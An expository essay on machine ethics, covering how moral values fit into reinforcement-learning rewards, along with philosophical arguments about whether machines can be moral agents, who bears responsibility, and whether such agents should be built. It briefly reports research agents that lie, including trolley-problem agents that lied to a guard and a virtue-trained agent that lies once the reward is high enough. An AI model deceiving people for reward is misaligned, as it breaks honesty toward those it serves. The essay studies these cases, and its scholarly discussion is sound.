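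A reward function omits the reasons behind moral judgments, which matter when beliefs change. A believer who thinks that God wills the greatest happiness agrees with a utilitarian about every act. If the believer became convinced that God wills torture, only the believer would have to change their mind about torture. Two agents trained on these people's original judgments would have identical rewards, so no one could tell from the rewards alone which agent's should be revised.

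The same method works in other directions. A Kantian can restate utilitarianism by claiming that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises happiness. Fitting a theory into a reward function is therefore no evidence that the theory was consequentialist all along. The philosopher Paul Hurley uses the term "consequentialist vacuum" for the view that consequentialism absorbs every serious rival.

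### Four kinds of moral vocabulary

If a reward is not by itself a moral judgment, designers need to know which moral words apply to which parts of their system. Knoks and Slavkovik borrow a classification from metanormative theory, the study of what moral and other norms have in common:

| Category | Examples | Parts of the system it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic | right, wrong, required, permitted | actions and policies |
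| Evaluative | good, bad, better than | actions, policies and rewards |
| Fittingness | appropriate, justified | actions and policies |
| Reason-based | a reason for, a reason against | rewards |

Knoks and Slavkovik call an action morally right if it belongs to a policy that maximises the moral reward. They do not call rewards themselves right or wrong, because rewards, like goodness, come in degrees and rightness does not.

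They also distinguish two kinds of explanation. If someone asks why it was right to donate to Doctors Without Borders, the answer is that people are dying. Asked why that is a reason to donate, a utilitarian will mention bad consequences and a Kantian will mention dignity. An agent with separate rewards could give the first answer by reporting which component favoured the donation, but its reward vector doesn't contain the second.

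All this requires a moral reward that is separate from the agent's own goal, because an act can be good for the agent but morally wrong. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 for arriving on time and −4 for knocking over a cyclist. If the designer adds the rewards, a run with both events scores 6, the same as a harmless late run with a task reward of 6. If the designer keeps the rewards separate, the runs score (10, −4) and (6, 0), and the first is clearly morally worse. This is why Knoks and Slavkovik would not call the ghost-avoiding Pac-Man agent moral.

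Separating the moral reward from the task reward gives designers a standard but does not ensure that it is a good one. A company could label its profits "moral reward", and the most profitable policy would then maximise it. Utilitarians also have to be careful about what they leave out of the moral reward. A customer's benefit from a prompt delivery is welfare, so it belongs in the moral reward even if it is also part of the robot's task.

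Knoks and Slavkovik have a deeper worry that moral reasons differ in kind and are more than numbers to be added. Someone who misses a promised dinner with a friend to save a drowning child has done the right thing but still owes the friend an apology. A single total does not show that a promise was broken, but a separate reward component does, so a designer could use that component to make the agent apologise.

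### The separateness of persons

John Rawls complained that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Visiting the dentist now to avoid worse pain later is sensible because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians accept the same trade when one person suffers and another benefits. *Separateness of Persons*, an article co-written by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, divides the objection into three versions.

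Nozick objects to sacrificing one person for others because that person gets nothing in return and has only one life. Utilitarians reply that the people saved also have only one life each, and that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts some uncompensated losses.

Another version of the objection is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. In one example, Connie has enough antidote for one of two poison victims. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she is as indifferent as she would be between a $20 note and two tens. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell agrees that this indifference is a moral mistake but denies that utilitarians have to make it. They can value each person's welfare separately, for that person's sake. Connie should then feel torn, and a loss remains regrettable even when a larger gain to someone else justifies it.

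Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes Lazar's objection that the indifferent view is a straw man. According to the objection, total well-being is just everyone's well-being taken together, so anyone who values the total for its own sake must also value each person's well-being for its own sake. But people do sometimes value only a total. In an example from *Value Receptacles*, someone offered an equally pleasant massage of either foot doesn't care which foot is massaged.

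A reward vector with one component per person can record how an action affects each person, which is lost when the rewards are summed. Saving one victim gives (1, 0) and saving the other gives (0, 1), while the sum is 1 in both cases. If the components are weighted equally, the agent still behaves exactly as it would with the sum. The vector preserves the information that regret would require, but it does not make the agent regret its choice.

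The remaining version of the objection does affect behaviour. In a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room and will suffer an hour of severe pain unless the station interrupts a football match. Many people think the station should interrupt it, however many viewers are watching. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off would protect Jones against a large audience, but an astronomically large one would still outweigh him. Maximin would protect him completely, but it would also rank giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth above preventing a nuclear war that started after that person's death.

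A designer could instead tell the agent to ignore benefits below some threshold. Derek Parfit showed that this can leave everyone worse off. Suppose it seems better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of others an extra minute each. In a community of just over a million people, we make this choice once for each person. Always choosing the year gives everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minutes gives everyone about two, because a year has only about half a million minutes. A reinforcement learning agent is especially prone to this problem because it makes many small choices. Applying the threshold to each person's return for the whole episode would solve it, but only if the episode is long enough to include all the choices.

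### Rights, and the difference between doing and allowing

A designer might try to protect rights by subtracting 1 from the reward whenever anyone violates a right. Under this reward function, the agent should kill one innocent person if that would stop somebody else from killing two, because there would be fewer violations. Nozick called a theory of this kind a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. He held that rights are side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations.

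The designer can fix this by penalising only the agent's own violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends a similar approach with the case of Abe, who could break his own promise to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he ought to prefer keeping his, even though two broken promises are worse than one.

The fix fails when all the violations are the agent's own. If breaking one promise today is the only way to avoid breaking two next week, an agent that adds up penalties will break it. Many deontologists would forbid that as well. A program that removes every promise-breaking action before the agent chooses would prevent the first violation. But next week every available action may break a promise, and the program would then remove them all. The designer then needs a fallback, and the obvious one is to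 break as few promises as possible.

Counting only deaths also leaves out the difference between killing and letting die. A second objective can add it, as in the simulated trolley problems, where the deontological score counted only harm that the agent caused. Act utilitarians would reply that the distinction makes no difference to the person who dies. Designers who include it must define what counts as causing harm. This is easy in a trolley problem with a "do nothing" option. A moving car has no such option, because if the software issues no new command and the car hits someone, most people would say that the car killed them.

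### Values that resist exact comparison

If two people are in equal danger and you can save only one, an extra dollar for saving one of them should not determine whom you save. An agent that maximizes a single numerical reward would choose the option with the dollar, because 1.000001 is more than 1. Chappell suggests that utilitarians can treat the two lives as only roughly equal in value, so that a small bonus makes an option better than it was without making it better than the alternative.

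The Pareto front has this structure. Suppose the reward vector has one component for each life and one for money. Saving Ann is (1, 0, 0), saving Ben is (0, 1, 0), and saving Ann with a dollar added is (1, 0, 1). Saving Ann with the dollar dominates saving Ann without it, but does not dominate saving Ben.

Brown uses a similar theory to show that some moral views cannot be restated as maximising one good. According to this theory, comparisons of welfare between people are meaningless, so an option is wrong only if another is better for someone and worse for nobody.

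| Option | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

When all three options are available, B is permitted and C is wrong, because A is better than C for Ann and no worse for Ben. If A is unavailable, both B and C are permitted. A single score would have to rank B above C in the first case and equal to C in the second, which violates dominance.

A designer can therefore use the Pareto front to express a moral view that no single reward captures. But the agent still has to choose, and it can go wrong if it keeps switching between options. For example, it could switch from saving Ann with the dollar to saving Ben, and then to saving Ann without the dollar. Neither new option is dominated by the one before it, but the agent ends up with something worse than it started with. Committing to one policy at the start prevents this.

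### Acts that are good enough

Maximising leaves little room for acts that are permissible but not the best. Suppose you own two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain. Two strangers are in equal pain but need only one each. Giving the painkillers away would relieve twice as much pain, yet most people think you may keep them.

One solution ranks acts in two ways. The first ranking counts only other people's welfare, and the second counts everyone's but multiplies your own by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative scores higher on both. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, keeping the tablets for yourself scores 0 on the first ranking and 10 on the second. Giving them to two other people scores 2 on both, so you may do either. A designer could represent the two rankings as two objectives, though the factor of ten is arbitrary. A robot with no welfare would have no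 such permission to favor itself, but it might need to respect the permission of the person it serves.

Another solution is to accept anything close enough to the best. Brown discusses a rule that permits any act with at least 80% of the highest available welfare. If three options produce 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the third option is wrong. If the first option produced 60 instead, the cut-off would fall to 80 and the third option would be right. No fixed score can reproduce this, but a program can if it finds the best return before setting the cut-off.

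The percentage is meaningful only if welfare has a real zero point. Adding 100 to every total in the first example gives 220, 200 and 180, with a cut-off of 176, so all three options become permissible. If the best available total is −10, the cut-off is −8 and even the best act is wrong. Satiation, as Roff suggests, could avoid these problems by setting a fixed level of "enough". All returns above that level would count equally, and an agent that could not reach it would do the best it could.

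### Motives and virtues

Knoks and Slavkovik's fittingness category also covers why someone acts. A person who donates because people are dying responds appropriately, while one who donates to look good does not, even though the charity receives the same amount. A utilitarian can reply that motives affect how we should judge the person, not whether the act was right. Someone who restates another moral theory as maximisation can count the motive as part of the outcome. But a reward function can score only what the designer can measure, so an extra objective for good motives would reward anything that looks like a good motive. Whether a machine can act for a reason at all is also disputed.

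Ghasemi and Crowley approach the problem through virtue ethics. Besides making the familiar objections to fixed rules and single rewards, they object that an agent can comply with rules without acquiring lasting habits. They propose treating virtues as stable dispositions of a whole policy. To test for honesty, researchers would change the agent's partners or make lying profitable, then see whether the agent stays honest. This test gives better evidence about character than a score from a single environment, though an agent could also pass by being inflexible.

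One of the methods they recommend, affinity-based reinforcement learning, starts with a template of virtuous behaviour that gives a probability for each action. The agent maximises

J = E[R] − λL

where R is its ordinary return, L is the average squared difference between its action probabilities and the template's, and λ sets how much the difference matters. Suppose the template is honest 90% of the time, a lie gains 1 unit of reward, and λ is 5. In a single choice between honesty and lying, the best policy is to be honest 80% of the time. If a lie gains 4 units, this falls to 50%.

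The agent will therefore lie if the reward for lying is large enough, which virtue is supposed to rule out. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that λ and the template are hard to choose, and that the experiments so far used a very simple game with one agent. They also suggest letting agents learn from imperfect role models and keeping a separate objective for each virtue. They leave open whether all such guidance eventually turns back into a single reward. In affinity-based learning, L depends on the agent's probabilities and not only on what it does. The agent can therefore strictly prefer a mixture of honesty and lying to either alone, unlike an agent with an ordinary reward, but it still maximises a single number, J.

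### Too many options to check

Even a designer with the perfect moral theory might be unable to compute what it requires. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. If each ingredient adds a fixed amount of taste, you can check 30 ingredients one at a time. But pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each be delicious and taste terrible together. If any combination of ingredients can interact like this, you have to check all 1,073,741,823 possible salads. At one per second, this takes about 34 years, and each extra ingredient doubles the time.

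A utilitarian government choosing among 30 public health measures would have the same difficulty if the measures interact. A problem is called intractable when the work grows this quickly. Reinforcement learning does not remove the difficulty. Standard algorithms can handle a Markov decision process with a million states, but 20 yes-or-no facts about the world produce that many, and 60 produce more than a billion billion.

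Stenseke finds similar obstacles for deontology and virtue ethics, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Rules have to apply correctly in unforeseen situations, and virtues have to be learned from limited experience. An earlier analysis, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, placed consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes, so replacing welfare with duties may not make the calculation easier.

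These results apply to exact solutions in the worst case, and an agent may do well with approximations. They also don't refute utilitarianism as an account of what makes acts right. As Brown points out, some goals, like falling asleep, are hard to reach by aiming at them directly, so a consequentialist may recommend rules of thumb. Roff thinks that utilitarianism is most coherent when the standard of rightness is also the method of decision, but intractability is a good reason to separate the two.

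### Acts, rules and whole policies

An optimal policy selects acts as an act utilitarian would, even though a policy is a kind of rule. Roff thinks rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism. When breaking a rule would do more good, its followers must either break it or be guilty of "rule worship". A policy can easily collapse in this way because it can contain a separate exception for every state. If the agent's sensors cannot distinguish a full school bus from an empty one, the agent has to treat both alike, but so would an act utilitarian with the same information.

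Policies do differ from single acts in one respect, which an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson illustrates. Wonderful things will happen if you raise both arms, and dreadful things if you raise only the left. Raising neither arm, or only the right, is acceptable. You can raise both, but if you raise the left, you will not in fact raise the right. Raising your left arm is therefore wrong if judged by its actual result, but right if judged as part of the best thing you could do. If the arms go up one after the other, Q-learning uses the second, more optimistic standard, as it did for the trolley agents that lied to a guard and then failed to push.

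The resemblance to rule utilitarianism becomes real when many machines run the same policy. Suppose 1,000 cars use the same software. The main road takes 15 minutes, and a short cut takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. A designer who trains one car while the others stay on the main road will find the short cut faster. If all 1,000 cars then adopt this policy, each journey takes 20 minutes. If the designer instead scores each policy by what happens when every car follows it, the best policy is to take the short cut with a probability of 25%, which gives an average journey of about 14.4 minutes.

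Act utilitarians with live traffic information could do equally well. With 250 cars on the short cut, one more would spend about 12.5 minutes there and delay the others by a total of 2.5 minutes, which adds up to the 15 minutes it would spend on the main road. But cars that choose at the same moment, without information about the others' choices, cannot make this calculation. Their designer has to choose one policy for all of them, and should test it with all of them following it.

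## Philosophical arguments about machines as moral agents

A designer could repair every omission in a reward function and still not have built a moral agent. Philosophers disagree about what else a moral agent needs, partly because they are often answering different questions:

- Can anyone assess a machine's acts as morally good or bad?
- Can a machine be responsible for its acts, so that blaming or punishing it makes sense?
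- Should anyone build a machine to make moral decisions?

Someone who thinks no machine can ever be responsible may still want a machine to distribute aid after a flood, if it does so more fairly than officials would.

### Four kinds of ethical machine

A widely cited classification comes from the philosopher James Moor. Moor (2006) sorted machines into four kinds, and illustrated them in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009):

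- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Aircraft systems that warn a pilot about the ground are an example.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in many kinds of situation, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles.
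- A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning mental states that are about something. Normal adult humans are the main example.

Moor thought that engineers should aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ones may never exist and implicit ones are too limited.

Agents that learn from an ethical reward don't fit neatly into this scheme. The commuter that learned to put garbage in a wastebasket has a table of expected returns. Norms helped produce those numbers but aren't in the table themselves, so the commuter looks most like an implicit ethical agent. MedEthEx, the medical advice program with three duties, is closer to an explicit one, though it handles only one kind of case.

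Moor suggested judging a robot's competence by asking it to justify its decisions, because people disagree too much for their decisions to serve as the standard. An agent that can report only that an act had the highest expected return would fail this test. Language models can write fluent justifications, but a persuasive justification need not describe what caused the decision.

### A definition that needs no mind

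Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose a way to assess a machine's acts without asking whether it has a mind. By their criteria, an agent is:

- interactive, because it changes its state in response to a stimulus;
- autonomous, because it can also change its state without one;
- adaptable, because it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A machine is a moral agent if it can act in ways that cause moral good or evil. It does not need free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals and organisations can also be moral agents.

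Whether something meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. A Q-learning agent is adaptable during training, because each reward can alter the table that guides its next action. When training stops, the table is fixed. A user who sees only the behaviour might still think the agent adapts, but a developer who can read the table knows it does not. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* takes the developer's view and argues that an agent with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour.

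Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. This test is easy to apply to software, but it is so strict that nearly every human would count as evil under any reasonable threshold. If the threshold were one killing per episode, the Craftax agent that kept to its budget in 99.6% of episodes would count as evil, just like an agent that exceeded it in every episode.

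Knoks and Slavkovik think the definition is best seen as stipulative. They find it useful because even rudimentary agents can harm people, and designers should reduce that harm. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* analyses the more traditional view that a moral agent must be accountable for its behaviour. Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" in a weaker sense, for anything that is the source of a good or evil act, and reserve "responsible" for agents with the right intentional states. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) replies that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating them as a proper target of praise or blame.

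Much of the debate over whether machines can be moral agents is about what "moral agent" means. A hospital needs to know whether a triage program harms patients, even if nobody can blame the program, and Floridi and Sanders offer terms for describing such harm. Their definition does not help the hospital decide whom to hold responsible.

### Intentions and freedom

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from a standard philosophical account of action with five conditions:

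1. The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving.
3. The internal states cause the movement.
4. The movement has an outward effect.
5. The effect is on someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions but argues that they fail the first. In her view, moral agency requires an intention to act that arises from the agent's freedom. To show how an intention differs from beliefs and desires, she imagines two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. John shoots her and Jack does not, because only John freely forms the intention to do it. Johnson argues that computers do not have mental states, and that even if we described their internal states as mental, they would not have intentions that arise from freedom.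 She concludes that computers are not moral agents and never can be.

Two copies of a reinforcement learning agent can also act differently in the same state if each explores at random 5% of the time, but few people would call that random difference a choice. Johnson considers neural networks whose behaviour seems less mechanical, and says we cannot know whether they are undetermined in the way that humans are. This is a reason to doubt that machines can be moral agents, but it doesn't show that they never can be. Philosophers who think that freedom is compatible with determinism would also deny that moral agency requires undetermined choices, in humans or machines.

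Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, makes the first condition easier for a machine to satisfy. On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if it has the right causal connection to beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler argues that a being can have these without feeling them. A traveller can pack a passport because they believe Switzerland is a country, without experiencing that belief. If an intention is a kind of plan, a machine that plans could have intentions. A Q-learning table is still a poor candidate, because it holds an estimate for each action but no plan. The planner that considered whether Hal should steal insulin is a better candidate.

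### Feeling and understanding

Véliz argues mainly from sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends without feeling empathy or guilt. She regards algorithms as similar to these zombies in the limited range of tasks where they replace people.

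She argues that moral agents must be able to act for moral reasons and answer to others for what they do. In her view, they can do this only if they understand what it means to hurt someone, which requires some experience of pain. Because algorithms feel nothing, she concludes that they are not moral agents, however well they behave.

If a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, the zombie may move, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason. She describes the "values" of an unfeeling machine as items on a list, possibly ranked by a number for their weight. This description fits a weighted sum, such as the one used by the self-driving car at the speed bump, where comfort has a weight of 0.4 although the car has never felt discomfort.

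Véliz also rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents, because she thinks no machine can identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without sentience. A machine without sentience can only follow proxies. For example, a program told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its designer could add an exception for vaccines, but the program would go wrong again in the next unforeseen case.

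Semler argues that moral understanding does not depend on feeling. Semler distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, in which information is available for memory and reasoning. On Semler's view, a moral agent needs access consciousness, but it can act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without phenomenal consciousness. Concepts such as equality and democracy do not seem to involve any particular feeling. Moor similarly thought that a robot could use a database of human needs to infer what people feel without sharing the feeling.

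Pain is the hardest concept for Semler's position. Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, because they have felt other pains. A machine that has felt nothing has no such experience to draw on. Still, a doctor who has never felt anything quite like a patient's pain can know that it is severe, that it is bad for the patient, and what will relieve it. It is unclear how much moral competence depends on also knowing what pain feels like.

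Véliz also uses the example of psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy, and who in her view cannot appreciate morality. The example supports her claim that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. It supports her claim about sentience less well, because psychopaths feel pleasure and pain but lack concern for other people. Courts also usually hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes.

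Véliz also wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that people can only programme it. This claim has become dated, because users can now change a language model's answer by arguing with it. Véliz could reply that a user's argument is just another input to the model, but then persuasion would no longer be a behavioural test, and her case would depend more on the premise that algorithms feel nothing.

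### Remorse and moral authority

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) draws on the work of the philosopher Raimond Gaita. In the paper's main example, Adam has to decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, who is in a coma. If his father dies, his organs can save three people. If treatment continues, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily that night.

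Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments. Brian has done nothing foolish, but Adam has thought too shallowly about his decision. Sparrow's explanation is that ethical decisions belong to particular people, whereas anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him. If Adam comes to feel remorse, it will be about what he decided, whatever the app recommended.

This leads to an argument that machines cannot be ethical. A being can face an ethical decision as its own only if it makes sense to think of it feeling remorse. That makes sense only if we can tell its real remorse from a pretence, which requires it to have a life among us and an expressive face and body, and machines have neither.

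Sparrow also thinks that the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. The same remark can be profound when it comes from someone who has lived through a similar dilemma and banal when printed on a tea towel. He therefore rejects training a machine on a collection of ethical judgments, and denies that there is any ethical expertise for it to learn. On his view, a designer who averages thousands of survey answers collects people's opinions but loses the life experience that gave those opinions weight.

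A utilitarian can agree that Adam was shallow and still say that the app may have given the right answer, which is what matters to the three patients waiting for organs. The requirement of an expressive face also seems too strong. Someone with complete facial paralysis can feel remorse, and others can learn of it from their writing and actions. Sparrow could reply that we already know this person as a human being with a history, but then the history matters more than the face. His claim is also more cautious than his title. He says that machines will lack the necessary moral personality for the foreseeable future, and that he struggles to imagine them ever having it.

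### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that no list of rules can capture human moral judgment, so a robot cannot replicate it. This is one of their two objections to autonomous weapons. It is strongest against top-down methods, because a neural network can learn from examples without anyone writing the rules down. Moor points out that people also make good decisions without an algorithm for ethics.

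The other objection applies even to a robot that always makes the decision a good human would make. Purves and colleagues ask us to imagine a racist soldier who joins a just war to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, but we still think something is wrong with his conduct. An autonomous weapon has no hatred but, like the soldier, it doesn't act for the reasons that justify the killing. Purves and colleagues conclude that its decisions are morally deficient in at least one respect, even if they are otherwise as good as a person's or better.

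The objection is modest, since it finds the weapon morally flawed only "in at least one respect". If the weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, a utilitarian would consider this far more important than its lack of motives. By the same reasoning, a driverless car that brakes for a child would be flawed, yet few parents would prefer a worse driver with better motives. The objection is more plausible as an explanation for people's unease about such weapons than as a sufficient reason to ban them.

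### Objections that depend on reward

Johnson, Véliz and Sparrow would deny moral agency to any machine that lacks intentions, feelings or a life of its own, whether it learns from rewards or follows hand-written rules. The objection about right reasons also applies to both kinds of machine, but it is stronger against a reward maximiser, which avoids hitting a child because doing so earns a higher reward. If its developers reversed the sign of that reward and retrained it, it would learn to hit the child just as efficiently.

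A reward maximiser also cannot question its own objective. Véliz observes that a killer robot cannot become a pacifist after reflecting on what it does. Abel and colleagues' agent, which asks whether baking cakes or killing people is ethical, is a partial exception because it tries to find out which goal is right. But it still assumes that a hidden reward function defines what is right.

The objection that values become quantities to be traded off against each other applies mainly to weighted sums. A designer can avoid it by ranking values lexicographically, or by building a machine that does not use a moral reward to decide what it ought to do.

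### Reason-based agents

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built an agent of this last kind. Dargasz argues that moral rewards commit designers to consequentialism and rule-based supervisors commit them to deontology, whereas people with no settled moral theory can still recognise reasons. The claim about rewards is too strong, for the same reasons as Roff's, but an agent can use explicit reasons even if that claim is false.

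The agent has to deliver a package across a river by a narrow bridge. If it collides with someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the water. Other people may fall in by accident, and they will drown unless the agent pulls them out. At each step:

1. The agent checks for two morally relevant facts, a person on the bridge and a person in the water.
2. It applies default rules, which lead from a fact to an obligation unless a higher-ranked rule overrides them. A person on the bridge gives it an obligation not to push, and a person in the water an obligation to rescue.
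3. If it cannot meet both obligations, a priority order determines which one is binding.
4. It then acts through separate neural networks. One has learned to deliver packages and another to rescue people. A third estimates the risk of pushing someone, and the program normally blocks any action with an estimate above 0.8.

The agent starts without the default rules and learns them from a "moral judge". For example, if it walks past a drowning person, the judge tells the agent that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. Dargasz wants people to act as the judge eventually, but used a program with fixed rules in the experiments. The agent learned from this program that rescuing someone takes priority over not pushing someone.

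Dargasz compared this agent with one trained by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, which calculates a sufficient weight for the ethical rewards. Each agent had 1,000 test episodes:

| | Reason-based agent | Weighted-sum agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

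The reason-based agent detected a conflict between its obligations in 44 episodes, equal to the number of pushes. The weighted-sum agent did better on results alone. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where someone would fall in, and waited there before delivering the package. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before the fall, which is why it made fewer rescues.

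Dargasz replies that it had learned the wrong lesson. It relied on the exact drowning time in one simulation, which a robot at a real river would not know. The judge did not know it either, and ranked rescue first on that basis. This is a fair warning about overfitting. But further tests show a weakness in the fixed ranking as well. Dargasz made drowning random, gave each collision a 50% chance of pushing the person in, and started every episode with the two obligations in conflict:

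| Chance of drowning at each step | People pushed, per 1,000 episodes | Rescues, per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| 11% | 458 | 719 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

Dargasz counts it as an advantage that the agent does not change its priorities when the risk rises from 10% to 11%, a difference with little moral significance. However, no difference in risk would change them. At 10%, waiting one more step would lower the chance of a successful rescue from about 76% to about 68%, but if the bridge cleared in that time, it would avoid nearly all of the 456 pushes, each of which puts another person in danger. Many people would wait, but the agent does not weigh this option because its reasoning does not use probabilities, as Dargasz acknowledges.

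Having the right reasons did not guarantee the right behaviour either. In a version with two bridges, Dargasz moved a stationary person from the left bridge to the right one. The agent still had its reason not to push anyone, but its risk network had been trained with the person on the left. It pushed people 438 times in 1,000 episodes and never detected a conflict. Retraining two of its networks solved the problem. The weighted-sum agent also failed after the same change, pushing people 195 times and making only 477 deliveries, and it needed a new weight and complete retraining. The reason-based method also coped better with a larger map, where the calculation of the ethical weight timed out after more than two hours.

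The design partly answers the objection about right reasons. An observer can see that the agent attempted a rescue because someone was in the water and rescue had priority. If acting for a reason means that a representation of the reason causes the act in the right way, this agent comes closer to acting for a reason than one that looks up the highest return. It is also arguably what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent, though only within a very small environment.

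Dargasz's design does not answer Véliz, who would see a ranked list of default rules as another list of items. The agent also still relies on reward to carry out its obligations. The judge expected it to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the risk network had learned only to avoid collisions, because its training penalised only collisions. The agent has no intentions in Johnson's sense and no remorse. Dargasz claims only that its actions are morally justifiable if its reasoning is sound, which depends on the judge. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists, but Sparrow does not believe in their expertise.

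### Responsibility and legal personhood

If a machine is not responsible for the harm it does, either people are responsible or nobody is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that philosophers have usually discussed the responsibility of people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences, and that technology makes responsibility harder to assign.

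Johnson gives the example of a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Nobody meant to kill that child, but designers made the mine to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to bury it. She calls artifacts "moral entities", which are neither agents nor morally neutral, and thinks the designer, the artifact and the user act together. Brey (2014) similarly calls them "moral factors". Johnson extends the analysis to programs that learn. Designers who cannot foresee what a program will do take a risk when they release it, so they should be careful. Sparrow agrees that designers or users are responsible even for what they could not anticipate, and adds that this may be a strong reason not to use AI when the stakes are high.

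Véliz thinks that calling algorithms moral agents would do practical harm, because the people who designed, commissioned and audited them could escape blame. She regards punishing a robot as only a show, since locking it up takes away nothing it values. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots that must tell combatants from civilians will make mistakes, and should be able to respond appropriately when people blame them. The two positions are compatible, because a penalty can change what a robot does next, which is one purpose of punishment, without giving anyone what they deserve. Moor would likewise repair or reprogram a faulty robot, and call it responsible only in the sense that it caused the harm.

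Legal personhood is separate from moral agency. A newborn baby is a legal person but not a moral agent, and people can sue a company whether or not it is a moral agent. A legislature could therefore make an AI system a legal person without settling whether it is a moral agent. In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. The worry about personhood is strongest if a manufacturer could shift its liability to a system that owns nothing, and weaker if the law kept the manufacturer liable as well.

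### Whether to build them

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2019), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined the usual arguments for building these agents. Supporters say that artificial moral agents are inevitable, that they would prevent harm and immoral use, that the public needs them in order to trust robots, that they would reason better than people, and that building them would improve our understanding of morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins found none of these arguments convincing, and argued that commercial development should stop until machine ethicists offer better reasons. The argument from harm is vulnerable because ordinary safety engineering can often prevent injuries without any moral reasoning, as in a lawnmower that switches off when someone lifts it.

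Formosa and Ryan (2021) reply in *Making Moral Machines* that blanket arguments for or against artificial moral agents are unhelpful, and that the debate should be about which kinds to use, where and for what purpose. They conclude that there are strong reasons to continue developing these agents responsibly. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, compare this paper with the one it replies to and note that neither argues explicitly from a particular ethical school.

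Formosa and Ryan have the stronger argument if "artificial moral agent" means what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent. A care robot may have to weigh a patient's privacy against the risk of a fall, and a simple cut-off switch cannot make that judgment. If the term means a machine that takes over responsibility from people, van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right to ask why anyone would want one.

In *Why Should We Ever Automate Moral Decision Making?*, Conitzer (2024) points out that moral reasoning, unlike logic, probability and strategic choice, has no widely accepted mathematical framework, and that a system that learns from human judgments may learn human mistakes. Conitzer still gives several reasons to expect AI systems to make decisions with a moral component. One is speed, since nobody can consult a person in the half second before a crash. Moor gives the example of relief after Hurricane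 Katrina, where a computer might have tracked needs and sent help more competently and with less bias than the officials did. He adds that competence is not always enough, since a person can reasonably insist on choosing what to eat even if a robot knows best.

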